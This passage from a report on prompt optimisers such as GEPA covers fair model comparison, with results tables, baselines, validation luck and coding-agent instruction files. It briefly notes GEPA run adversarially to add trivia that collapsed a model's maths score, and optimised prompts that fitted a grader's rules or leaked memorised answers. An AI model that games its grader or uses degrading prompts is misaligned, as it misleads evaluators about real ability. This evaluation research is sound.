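- **Rewrite.** The new prompt is "Complete this Python function. The docstring's examples do not cover every case. Follow the description, and check your code on an input unlike the examples."
- **Acceptance check.** On the same three tasks, the model now solves two. The average has risen from 1/3 to 2/3, so GEPA accepts the prompt.
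- **Validation score.** The new prompt solves 33 of the 50 validation tasks. It solves five that the seed prompt failed, and fails three that the seed prompt solved.

Both prompts stay in the pool because each solves tasks that the other doesn't. The round used 56 rollouts (three for the old prompt, three for the new one and 50 for validation). It would have used only six if the new prompt had been rejected.

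The acceptance check is weak. If every attempt at every task had a 60% chance of success, a rewrite that made no difference would outscore the old prompt on three tasks about one time in three. The validation result is not much stronger evidence here, because equally good prompts could easily split eight tasks five to three. GEPA relies on many such rounds, and on enough validation tasks to tell the resulting prompts apart.

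### The results in the GEPA paper

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks with two models, GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3 8B. HotpotQA and HoVer require a system to find the right Wikipedia articles, IFBench tests whether a model obeys precise instructions, and PUPA tests whether a system can get help from an outside model without revealing private information. The other two are mathematics benchmarks. To make the comparison with MIPROv2 fair, they gave both optimisers nearly the same number of rollouts on each benchmark. The results for GPT-4.1 Mini were:

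| Benchmark | Seed prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 | 65.7 |
| IFBench | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 | 56.0 |
| HoVer | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| PUPA | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 | 96.5 |
| AIME-2025 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| Average | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 | 66.4 |

The paper's headline average gains for this model are 13.3 percentage points for GEPA with merging, 12.2 without merging, and 5.6 for MIPROv2. For Qwen3 8B, GEPA gained 9.6 points, or 7.2 with merging, and MIPROv2 gained 2.6. A reinforcement-learning method that changes the model itself gained 3.7 points with 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, while GEPA used 1,839 to 7,051.

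HotpotQA accounts for a large share of these average gains. Without it, GPT-4.1 Mini's average gain falls to 8.4 points with GEPA (without merging) and 2.8 with MIPROv2, which still leaves GEPA well ahead. AIME-2025 has only 30 different questions, each asked five times, so the ten-point gain there depends on very few problems.

Agrawal and colleagues don't rank Qwen3 8B against GPT-4.1 Mini, but their scores show that GEPA reversed the order on three of the six benchmarks. Qwen3 8B led by 4.3 points on HotpotQA and 2.2 on PUPA with the seed prompts, but GPT-4.1 Mini led by 6.7 and 2.6 with GEPA. On HoVer, GPT-4.1 Mini led by 11 points with the seed prompts and trailed by 0.7 with GEPA, a difference of two of the 300 test claims.

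#### Minimal seed prompts

The seed prompts for HotpotQA, HoVer, IFBench and PUPA are all minimal. IFBench's first prompt is "Respond to the query", and one of HotpotQA's is "Given the fields `question`, `summary_1`, produce the fields `query`." The HotpotQA prompt has no instruction to find articles that the first search missed, whereas GEPA's prompt includes this instruction in detail. Much of the gain on HotpotQA therefore probably comes from information that a person who knew the system could have included from the start. The two mathematics benchmarks start from a basic chain-of-thought program. None of the six comparisons includes a strong hand-written prompt, so the results show how far GEPA improves on a bare prompt but not whether it beats a prompt that a person wrote carefully.

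In Opsahl-Ong and colleagues' experiments, the seed prompt that comes closest to being detailed is the one for HotpotQA with special rules, which states the rules. Optimising only the instructions still raised the score from 6.0% to 14.6%, but the low starting score suggests that the seed prompt was not strong.

#### Writing code for specialised chips

The paper also includes two early experiments on code, both with GPT-4o. In the first, an agent wrote small programs, called kernels, for an AMD chip and was scored on how fully they used the chip's vector hardware. The agent could revise its code up to ten times, and it scored 4.25% on average. Adding passages from technical manuals raised the score to 16.33%, and MIPROv2 raised that to 19.03%. GEPA reached 30.52%, and a single prompt from its search reached 26.85%. The second experiment used 35 tasks for Nvidia GPUs, and GEPA raised the share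 of kernels that ran faster than standard PyTorch code from almost zero to over 20%.

These figures are not comparable with those in the table above. GEPA used the same tasks for training and validation, and the aim was to find the best solution to each, so there was no test on new problems. The feedback could also include sections of the manuals that matched a compiler error, so the prompts gave GPT-4o knowledge about unfamiliar hardware. That helps someone who needs the kernels, but the results are weak evidence of how a better-worded prompt would change an ordinary coding score.

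Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, to find a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail. GEPA added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the prompt, which cut the model's AIME-2025 score from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended with a literal copy of the final-answer placeholder instead of a number, so the model may have solved many of those problems despite the low score.

### Settings to fix before the search

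An evaluator comparing models under optimised prompts has to fix the seed prompt, the target model's settings, the model that writes the revisions, the feedback, the budget, the number of runs and the rule for choosing the final prompt. Each of these choices can favour one model or make the result hard to interpret.

#### Seed prompt

A bare seed prompt inflates the optimiser's gain, because any sensible instruction is an improvement. It can also omit information that the optimiser can't discover. On Heart Disease, the seed prompt gave no criteria for a diagnosis, and searching over instructions alone didn't help. A strong seed prompt leaves less to gain. *ESPO* (2026), which introduces a rival optimiser, reports that GEPA then keeps adding minor rules, so the prompt grows while accuracy stagnates. Every model should start from the same seed prompt, and the results should show its score with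 that prompt beside its score with the optimised one.

To measure an optimiser's effect, the unoptimised and optimised scores must come from the same template and software. In *MAGE* (2026), a chain-of-thought program built for MIPROv2 scored 71.1% before optimisation and 68.9% after. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs, but if the optimised score had been compared with that of a weaker prompt, the optimiser would have appeared to produce a gain that came from the chain-of-thought program.

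#### Target model

The search should use the exact model version, temperature and reasoning setting of the final test. A prompt optimised for one model can help another, but usually less. GPT-4.1 Mini gained 9.0 points on average from prompts that GEPA had optimised for Qwen3 8B, compared with 12.2 from prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. If an evaluator optimises a prompt for one model and uses it for all, that model has an advantage. The 9.0-point gain suggests that most of what GEPA found was useful information about the tasks, not wording that suited one model.

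#### Model that writes the revisions

Agrawal and colleagues had Qwen3 8B optimise its own prompts, while Opsahl-Ong and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5 to write instructions for Llama-3-8B. When each model revises its own prompts, the comparison also measures skill at writing prompts. Using one outside model to revise them all avoids this, but the prompts may suit models related to it. A company should choose the arrangement it would use in practice. For a benchmark, a single outside model is easier to justify, provided the report names it.

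#### Feedback

For code, the optimiser can receive only a pass or fail, or also the compiler's message, the failed input and the expected output. The fuller feedback makes a useful diagnosis possible, but it also lets answers leak into the prompt. GEPA's instructions to the revising model even include "identify all niche and domain specific factual information about the task". *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) found memorised answers in its optimised prompts. These answers did not raise scores on new tasks, but they would have on a benchmark that reused the training problems. Checking the final prompt for function names, test values and fragments of solutions takes a few minutes.

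The evaluator should also fix any fault in the extractor before the search. Otherwise the optimiser may use its budget learning to avoid stray text.

#### Budget

Evaluators should set the budget in rollouts, since a GEPA round can use six rollouts or several hundred, depending on whether the new prompt passes the acceptance check. Agrawal and colleagues report that validation used most of GEPA's rollouts. A smaller validation set leaves more rollouts for new prompts but makes the choice among them less reliable. The rollout budget excludes calls to the model that revises the prompts. In the paper's experiments, each search made between 17 and 92 of these calls, few enough that the total cost for GPT-4.1 Mini across all six benchmarks was $86. The same number of rollouts would cost far more with coding agents that work on a task for an hour.

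#### Number of runs

GEPA picks batches and candidates at random, so a second search can return a different prompt. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) ran most of its no-merge searches three times each. The standard deviation of the test score ranged from 0.8 to 5.1 points, depending on the task and model, and on HotpotQA it was 4.0 for both GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3 8B. With that much variation, a lead of a few points is doubtful if each model had only one search. Some large losses from merging also mostly disappeared when the researchers repeated the runs. In the GEPA paper, merging lowered Qwen3 8B's IFBench score from 38.6% to 28.2%, and a repeat might have shown that this drop was also due to chance.

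The evaluator should report the average test score over several searches. Reporting only the best score would inflate the result through luck, which the separate test tasks were meant to prevent.

#### Final selection rule

GEPA and MIPROv2 both return the prompt with the highest validation score, however small its lead. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied at 16 of 24 on the development tasks but differed by 8.3 points on 120 new ones. A sensible rule is to keep the seed prompt unless a candidate beats it by a margin fixed in advance, and to prefer the shorter prompt when two are tied. If several prompts are close, scoring them again on additional validation tasks takes little compute compared with the search. The evaluator should write down the chosen rule before seeing any test scores and apply it to every model.

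## Checking an optimised prompt against simple baselines

Papers on prompt optimisers usually compare the optimised prompt with the seed prompt, which is often a single bare sentence. Someone ranking models needs a stronger baseline, such as a prompt written by hand in ten minutes. If that prompt does just as well, the search has added cost and random variation, and any change it made to the ranking is suspect.

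### Four prompts to beat

An evaluator should run four simple alternatives for each model:

- The vanilla prompt.
- The vanilla prompt with one added sentence asking for chain-of-thought. In Aali and colleagues' HELM experiment, this captured nearly all of what the optimisers gained.
- A competent hand-written prompt by someone who knows the task and has read some failed replies. It should state the output format and any rule that the tests enforce.
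- The best set of solved examples from a random search, which needs no model to write instructions.

The evaluator picks the best of the four baselines on validation tasks, then compares it with the optimised prompt on unseen tasks. None of the experiments below covers all four, so most show only part of what an optimiser adds.

### Results on coding tasks

Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, tested models on 328 Python problems that each require a particular version of a library. In a typical failure, the model calls a plotting function with an argument that the required version no longer accepts. The researchers first improved their prompts with an Anthropic tool that rewrites prompts. They then ran an optimiser on the system prompt of four OpenAI models for up to five rounds, and separately tried chain-of-thought. These are the percentages of problems solved:

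| Model | Starting prompt | Optimised | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 49.1 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 50.0 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2 | 42.1 | 24.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 33.8 | 37.5 | 11.9 |

Each score has a standard error of up to 2.8 points, so none of the optimiser's effects is clearly distinguishable from noise. GPT-4.1 overtook GPT-4o, but the change was small, from two problems behind to three ahead.

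The starting prompt was already good, so there was probably little to gain. A general system prompt also can't specify which arguments each version of a library accepts. When Misra and colleagues put relevant documentation into the prompt instead, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 38.1% to 55.2%.

Chain-of-thought prompting changed scores much more than the optimiser did, and many of the changes were drops. OpenAI's o1 fell from 51.2% to 41.2%, while o3-mini rose from about 45% to 50.9%, overtaking o1. These runs also required the model to return its steps as a list in a structured reply, and part of the loss may come from that format. A request for reasoning belongs among the baselines, but an evaluator shouldn't assume that it helps.

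In *FEM-Bench* (2026), Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues asked models for code that simulates how structures bend and buckle. They used GEPA to check whether their standard prompt was holding the models back. The search used 30 of the 33 tasks. The other three were versions of the hardest task, which is to find the load at which a frame buckles. One version supplies all the helper functions, one supplies some, and one supplies none. Both models solved the version with all the helpers every time. On the other two, they succeeded this many times out of five:

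| GEPA budget | Gemini 3 Pro, some helpers | Gemini 3 Pro, no helpers | GPT-5, some helpers | GPT-5, no helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Light | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Heavy | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

With the light budget, GEPA's prompt for Gemini was "Solve the problem and provide the answer in the correct format." With the heavy budget, the prompts for both models listed the coefficients of a 12-by-12 matrix that the buckling calculation needs. No model in the study had worked out that matrix unaided. GEPA had the coefficients because producing the matrix was one of the training tasks and the feedback included the reference code.

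Mohammadzadeh and colleagues conclude that GEPA found no generally useful improvement and that real gains required specialist knowledge in the prompt. The medium budget is the most misleading for a ranking. At that budget, GPT-5 appears able to solve a problem that Gemini can't, but Gemini solves it every time when its prompt includes the formula. The formula is added information, so a fair comparison would give it to both models.

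Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, can also choose changes to a prompt. Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026), in *Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to revise the text of each problem separately. At each step, it keeps the text, changes individual words or has a language model rewrite the whole. The reward depends on how many unit tests the resulting code passes. The results on HumanEval+ were:

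| Model | Original text, one attempt | One rewrite, one attempt | Random choice of changes, ten steps | Learned choice of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 15.1 | 25.6 | 31.1 | 60.2 |
| CodeLLaMA | 33.0 | 32.3 | 38.1 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 89.9 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 91.3 |

The weak models gained a lot, but the strong one, DeepSeek-Coder, gained only 1.4 points, which is less than one problem in a test set of about 33. On APPS, a harder benchmark where it failed more often, one rewrite raised its score from 18.3% to 24.6%, so it could still benefit from clearer text.

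The last two columns, though, count a problem as solved if the program from any step passes, so they are closer to pass@k than to ordinary pass@1. The learned choices clearly beat random ones, but the comparison lacks the obvious baseline of sampling several programs from the original text and counting a success if any of them passes.

Some of the rewrites probably also add information. In the researchers' example of the method, the original problem asks for tuples that match "a given condition", and the final version asks for tuples of length k, which a reader could not have worked out from the original. In any case, the order of the three models stayed the same on all three benchmarks.

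The best evidence for optimisers on code comes from *HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5 on four benchmarks, one in SQL, one in the graph-database language Cypher and two in Python. Its optimiser raised pass@1 by 7.6 points over the initial prompt, and pass@1 rose another 2.0 points when the model could revise each program after running it. The optimiser did better than GEPA, MIPROv2 and two other optimisers with roughly equal numbers of rollouts.

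HERO differs from GEPA mainly in how it accepts a new prompt. It runs the old and new prompts on the same problems and accepts the new one only if the number of newly fixed solutions exceeds the number of newly broken ones by more than a set margin. It also rejects prompts that copy reference answers or details of single problems. The type of task may matter as much as the method. Database queries follow conventions that a question can leave unstated, such as which columns to return, and a prompt can state these once for all queries. A person could write those rules too, but Lu and colleagues list no hand-written prompt among their comparisons.

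### Four conditions on the same questions

The cleanest comparison of minimal, hand-written and optimised prompts doesn't involve code. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran two reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, on 500 HotpotQA questions and 250 competition problems from MATH-500. Besides GEPA, they tested SkillOpt, which makes small edits to a page of instructions and keeps an edit only if the score on a selection set rises. The HotpotQA scores measure how many words an answer shares with the reference, and the MATH-500 scores are percentages of correct answers:

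| Prompt | HotpotQA, DeepSeek | HotpotQA, Qwen | MATH-500, DeepSeek | MATH-500, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line | **81.5** | **82.2** | 85.2 | 82.8 |
| Hand-written | 79.4 | 79.7 | 87.2 | 86.8 |
| GEPA | 80.9 | **82.2** | **90.8** | **90.4** |
| SkillOpt | 75.3 | 78.9 | 85.6 | 86.4 |

On MATH-500, GEPA beat the hand-written prompt by 3.6 points for both models. On HotpotQA, nothing beat the one-line prompt. GEPA's search for Qwen returned that seed prompt unchanged, and SkillOpt and the hand-written prompt both scored significantly lower. If the hand-written prompt had been the only baseline, an evaluator might have credited GEPA with a gain of more than two points for Qwen, even though GEPA had not changed the prompt.

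By contrast, GPT-4.1 Mini gained 31 points on HotpotQA in Agrawal and colleagues' paper, where the system had to search for the articles itself. In the newer experiment, each question came with ten paragraphs, including the ones needed to answer it. The gap between the two results is good evidence that most of the original gain came from instructions about searching.

### Six optimisers on chess puzzles

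Lesort and colleagues ran six optimisers on eight models, with three searches for each combination, and tested the prompts on 559 chess puzzles. One optimiser didn't work with one model, which left 47 combinations. Average accuracy rose in 25 of them, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. In the other four, every search returned the original prompt. Only 14 of the gains were statistically significant, even without correcting for the number of tests. MIPROv2 lowered the average for five of the eight models.

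Whether optimisation changed the ranking depended on the optimiser. These are the average scores of three closely matched models:

| Optimiser | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 31.7 | **31.9** |
| Bootstrap few-shot | **32.4** | 23.2 | 28.9 |
| Bootstrap with random search | **33.2** | unchanged | 30.6 |
| COPRO (instructions only) | 29.1 | 31.0 | **unchanged** |
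| GEPA | 27.0 | 31.5 | **32.2** |
| MIPROv2 | **33.0** | 30.1 | 29.9 |
| SIMBA (rules and examples) | **33.9** | unchanged | 32.7 |

Flash Lite comes first under four of the optimisers and last under GEPA and COPRO. If each model uses its best prompt, Flash Lite leads Muse Spark by only 1.1 points, and both scores varied by about a point between searches. Flash Lite leads Luna by 2.2 points.

All four optimisers that ranked Flash Lite first select solved puzzles as examples. Random search, the simplest way of choosing them well, gained 6.9 points, compared with 7.6 for SIMBA. The other two models also needed less help. Luna wrote about 1,500 tokens per move and Muse Spark more than 8,000, compared with about 14 for Flash Lite, so both were already working through each position. Examples still lowered Luna's score by 8.5 points under bootstrap few-shot, which doesn't test whether the examples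 help before using them.

The seed prompt was a one-line instruction to find the best move. Lesort and colleagues say they didn't test whether optimisers beat the best manual prompt for each model.

### A search without feedback

GEPA's feedback on failures and MIPROv2's statistical model are additions to a simpler process, in which an optimiser proposes prompts and keeps the one with the best validation score. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested what these additions are worth by removing them. The control works like this:

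1. Draw a few random examples from the training tasks.
2. Show them to a language model and ask for a prompt.
3. Score the prompt on a fixed set of validation tasks.
4. Keep it if it beats the best one so far, and repeat.

In the control, the model that writes the prompts never sees a failed reply or an earlier prompt. On the six benchmarks from the GEPA paper, GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 61.1% with both the control and GEPA, compared with 50.2% without optimisation. The control used 55% fewer rollouts than GEPA and cost 32% less. With Qwen3 8B, the control averaged 62.1% and GEPA 62.5%.

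The averages were equal, but the results differed by task. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA was ahead by 6.0 points on HotpotQA and 4.7 on LiveBench-Math, while the control was ahead by 5.0 on HoVer and 4.0 on PUPA. On HoVer, the control trailed GEPA with a small budget and moved ahead only after an extended search. These are single runs, and Chen didn't test code generation. Still, they suggest that feedback on failures helps on some multi-step tasks and adds little on several others.

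GEPA reversed the order of GPT-4.1 Mini and Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA, PUPA and HoVer, both in Agrawal and colleagues' scores and in Chen's runs. The control also reversed their order on PUPA and HoVer, and did so on HotpotQA when it had six times as many rollouts. An evaluator who wants to know whether two models would change places after tuning may not need anything more elaborate than the control.

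The optimiser StablePrompt uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts. In a second experiment, Chen removed this training. Scores on text classification stayed within half a point, but the trained version scored about two points higher on open-ended generation and a broad exam.

### What a prompt can repair

Headroom is the share of a model's failures that a better prompt could fix, and it limits what any optimiser can achieve. Nobody can measure it directly, because a search that finds no better prompt may have missed one. *Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) sorts failures by cause, which allows a rough estimate. A model may lack the knowledge or ability, hit a limit that cuts its reply short, or misunderstand the instructions or the required format. According to the paper, prompts can fix only the misunderstandings.

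Their experiments are mostly consistent with this. When they limited replies to 150 tokens, every optimiser's prompt scored about as badly as the unoptimised one. On 190 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, five methods scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, and a GEPA-style search ran for 28 rounds without accepting a new prompt. Many of their other tests used only 20 questions and could have missed a moderate gain.

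On a financial analysis task, by contrast, GEPA raised GPT-6's score from 0.70 to 0.84, although another optimiser, ESPO, had found no improvement. GEPA had inferred the grader's scoring rules from the feedback and included them in a section of its prompt. Removing that section lowered the score by 0.035, so about a quarter of the gain came from fitting the grader. Yang and Li attribute the rest to clearer instructions about accounting terms and the order of calculations. The task had few test examples, but the result suggests that one failed search is not enough to conclude that a better prompt would not help.

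### Gains from format and length limits

A prompt can raise a model's score without helping it solve anything new. Giummarra and colleagues checked every MATH-500 problem on which GEPA's prompt changed DeepSeek's result. DeepSeek had failed 37 problems with the one-line prompt. With GEPA's prompt, it passed 18 of these but failed four others that it had passed before.

In 12 of the 18 repaired cases, the original reply had reached the 4,096-token limit before giving an answer. GEPA's prompt included an instruction to output only the boxed result, and the model then finished within the limit. In the other six, the original answer was right but in a form the grader rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. Giummarra and colleagues found no case where the new prompt had visibly corrected faulty mathematics, though they could not inspect the reasoning in the 12 unfinished replies.

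That gain amounts to 18 of 37 failures, or about half the headroom. It is weaker evidence for optimisation than it seems, because a higher token limit and a more tolerant grader might have fixed most of those failures, and for every model at once. The cause of Qwen's gain is less certain because there is no such breakdown for it. Its optimised prompt also requires boxed answers and warns against exhaustive searches, so shorter replies may have contributed there too.

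On coding benchmarks, the equivalent failures are a program cut off before its last line and one that the extractor can't find. If an optimiser's gain comes from fixing these, a ranking under optimised prompts mainly shows which models' scores the original settings had lowered most. Counting truncated and unparsable replies before and after the search would quickly show whether this is the case.

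### Lucky prompts and memorised examples

The previous section showed how choosing among many prompts inflates the winner's validation score. Giummarra and colleagues give a rough formula for the size of the effect. If k candidates are really no better than the seed, the best of them will still appear to gain about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

Here n is the number of validation tasks, and σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the candidate's score and the seed's. For SkillOpt on MATH-500, σ was 0.24, n was 50 and k was 20, which gives 0.083, or 8.3 points. The formula runs somewhat high. A simulation with the actual score differences gave a typical lucky gain of 6.2 points. For DeepSeek, the four searches compare as follows, in points:

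| Search | Validation tasks | Candidates | Typical gain from luck | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 2.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 5.9 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

The GEPA rows use a combined score that also rewards correct formatting. The only search that produced a real gain on the test was the one whose validation gain was clearly too large to be luck. But a large validation gain doesn't guarantee a test gain. With Qwen, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on HotpotQA's selection set and lost 3.2 on the test. Qwen started at 62% on that selection set, about 20 points below its test score with the one-line prompt, so something other than the instructions may have lowered that starting score.

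The choice of validation tasks can matter more than their number. For Qwen3 8B on AIME-2025, Chen initially used the first 15 of 45 validation problems. The winning prompt scored 73.3% on them but 46.0% on the test, slightly below the unoptimised prompt. With 15 problems drawn at random, the winning prompt scored 66.7% on validation and 55.3% on the test. More searching can also hurt test performance. On LiveBench-Math, tripling the rollouts raised the validation score but lowered the test score.

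Some prompts fail on new tasks because they contain details specific to the training tasks. SkillOpt's instructions for MATH-500 included sensible general strategies, but also a fact about distances in a regular octahedron and a shortcut for right triangles with sides 8, 15 and 17, both taken from training problems. On PUPA, GEPA's prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini accumulated exceptions from the training conversations and grew to over 6,000 characters. The control's prompt had about 1,500 characters, half of which stated one general rule for removing private details. It scored 94.1%, compared with 90.1% for GEPA's prompt.

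### Feedback that doesn't work like a gradient

Researchers sometimes call written criticism of a prompt a "textual gradient". In ordinary machine learning, the gradient is a calculated direction in which a small enough change to the model reduces its error on the examples used. Written criticism comes with no such guarantee, because a language model can describe a failure correctly and still propose a rule that breaks other answers.

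In Giummarra and colleagues' four SkillOpt searches, only seven of 80 proposed edits improved on the best score so far, and two of those seven produced the instructions that lowered HotpotQA scores. For DeepSeek, the edit added an instruction to include qualifiers in answers. A reply such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" then lost marks because the reference answer was just "8,211". Most of GEPA's candidates for DeepSeek on HotpotQA scored well below the seed prompt in validation, even though each had passed the check on a small batch of training tasks.

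Progress can also be abrupt. For Gemini 3 Pro on the buckling task, the light and medium budgets gave no improvement, but the heavy one raised the score from zero to five out of five. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a search without early gains will fail, or that one with early gains will keep improving. HERO's paired acceptance test is a sensible response because it checks each proposal before accepting it, measuring both what it fixes and what it breaks.

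### Using one model's prompt for another

An evaluator could save money by optimising a prompt for one model and using it for all of them. Lesort and colleagues tried this with the chess prompts. Of 49 pairings of a prompt with a model it was not made for, 31 scored above the model's baseline, 16 scored below it and two matched it. The prompt made for Flash Lite, the model that had gained the most from optimisation, lowered the scores of five of the seven other models.

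The prompt made for Jev 1.13, a weak model that picks from a list of legal moves, raised the scores of all seven models. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 14.5% to 17.6%, above the 16.3% it averaged when the best optimiser was run on it directly. So useful advice can transfer between models, but a prompt's gain on its original model is a poor guide to whether it contains such advice. If an evaluator gives every model a prompt optimised for one model and the ranking changes, the change may reflect only which models the prompt suits.

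Prompts may also fail to transfer to a broader version of the same task. Three models with better scores on chess puzzles showed no significant improvement in games against the chess program Stockfish from standard openings.

### When to run an optimiser

For a comparison of models, these results support a fairly strict order of work:

1. Repair the test first. Fix the extractor, raise token limits that cut off replies, and give every model any information that the tests require.
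2. Run the vanilla, chain-of-thought and hand-written prompts on validation tasks, and keep the best one for each model.
3. Read a sample of each model's remaining failures and estimate how many a better prompt could repair.
4. Multiply the failure rate by that share. The result is the most that the model could gain.
5. Run an optimiser only if the trailing model's possible gain is larger than its gap to the leader, or if the gain itself would be worth having in the final application.

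Suppose model B trails model A by 6 points and fails 20% of the problems. If a quarter of its failures look repairable, B could gain at most 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 5 points, which would not close the gap even if A gained nothing. If B instead fails 40%, the limit is 10 points and a search makes sense. The estimate is rough, as the GPT-6 result shows, so a search is also worth trying in borderline cases.

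The search should begin with random sets of examples, or with Chen's method of proposing prompts and keeping the best. GEPA or HERO is worth the extra effort when the failures suggest that the prompt is missing rules the model could follow, such as the conventions of a company's database. Every model should get several searches and the same number of rollouts.

The optimised prompt then has to beat the best simple prompt on fresh tasks by a margin fixed in advance. Both prompts should run on the same day, because providers sometimes change a model without notice. Yang and Li measured 87% with one prompt on GPQA Diamond and 65% with the identical text two days later. If the optimised prompt doesn't win by the set margin, the simple one is the better choice and usually cheaper to run. On MATH-500, GEPA's prompt made Qwen's replies shorter, but the prompt was so long that total token use per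 answer still rose by 63%.

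## Testing prompts and scaffolds for coding agents

Most of the experiments so far scored a model's reply to a single prompt. A coding agent instead works on a task in a software repository by reading and editing files, running commands and looking at the results, often for dozens of steps. The scaffold, or harness, runs this loop and supplies the tools. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are scaffolds from model developers, and mini-SWE-agent is a small open-source one.

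An agent's prompt has several authors. The scaffold's developer writes the system prompt and the descriptions of the tools. The repository's maintainers may add an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the scaffold gives to the model at the start. The user writes the request. After that, the scaffold adds the output of every command to the text the model reads.

This should make agents less sensitive to some of the faults described earlier. The evaluator tests the changed files, so stray text around the code does no harm, and an agent can notice a mistake when a program crashes. But the agent never sees the tests that decide its score, so if it misunderstands what the user wants, the error may go uncorrected. An instruction can also change how many steps the agent takes, and so its cost, without affecting the score.

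Most of the experiments below use SWE-bench or one of its successors. Each task consists of a real repository, as it was before a bug fix or new feature, and the problem description from GitHub. The agent changes the code, and hidden tests check the result.

### Instruction files in the repository

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether instruction files help coding agents. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. They were tested on SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks from popular Python repositories without instruction files, and on the paper's own benchmark, CTXBENCH, which has 138 tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written one.

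Each agent worked once without a file and once with a file that the same model had written, using the scaffold's recommended command. On CTXBENCH, it also worked with the developers' file. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks solved, the average number of steps and the average cost per task in US dollars:

| Benchmark and file | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 mini | Qwen3-30B-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
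| SWE-bench Lite, none | 59.9 / 54.4 / 1.30 | 56.6 / 12.5 / 0.32 | 47.7 / 40.9 / 0.18 | 31.1 / 29.7 / 0.12 |
| SWE-bench Lite, model-written | 58.7 / 57.2 / 1.51 | 54.4 / 12.7 / 0.43 | 47.6 / 45.2 / 0.22 | 32.4 / 32.2 / 0.13 |
| CTXBENCH, none | 73.2 / 40.7 / 1.15 | 65.2 / 12.1 / 0.38 | 54.3 / 40.6 / 0.18 | 45.7 / 31.5 / 0.13 |
| CTXBENCH, model-written | 65.2 / 46.5 / 1.33 | 68.1 / 13.1 / 0.57 | 50.7 / 46.9 / 0.20 | 47.1 / 34.2 / 0.15 |
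| CTXBENCH, developer-written | 70.3 / 45.3 / 1.30 | 68.1 / 13.6 / 0.54 | 55.8 / 46.6 / 0.19 | 53.6 / 32.8 / 0.15 |

Model-written files lowered the average success rate by about half a point on SWE-bench Lite and two points on CTXBENCH, while developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant. Developer-written files beat model-written ones (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons, with no correction for multiple tests. The effect on cost was much clearer. Model-written files raised cost by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CTXBENCH, and developer-written files raised it by 19%.

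The order of the models changed in only one of the five conditions. With model-written files on CTXBENCH, Sonnet 4.5 went from 11 tasks ahead of GPT-5.2 to four behind. Each agent ran once per condition, and each score has a standard error of about four points, so a repeat might well restore the original order. The two agents also used different files, since each wrote its own. When both used the developers' file, Sonnet 4.5 was three tasks ahead.

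The agents followed the files. They used the package manager `uv` an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't, and they ran more tests and searched more of the repository. The extra work mostly didn't lead to more correct solutions. Nearly all the files that three of the models wrote contained an overview of the repository, but agents with a file took about as many steps to reach the code that needed changing as agents without one, or more.

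The model-written files probably repeated mostly what was already in the repository. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation, these files raised success by 2.7 points on average, so a maintainer of a poorly documented project might benefit from one. An ordinary comparison of models can reasonably keep each repository's own file in place for every model, and has little reason to generate new ones.

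### Missing knowledge or missing skill

A smaller experiment from July 2026 looked more closely at why the files do so little. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, from three Python repositories. The agent received no file, the full AGENTS.md in its prompt, or a set of wiki pages that it could consult when it wanted. With three runs per task and condition, this gave 288 scored runs:

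| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| Full AGENTS.md | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Wiki pages | 55.6 | 52.9 |

Two of the tasks were only for Codex, so the results are not evidence of a rank reversal, even though Codex appears to lead without a file and trail with the wiki.
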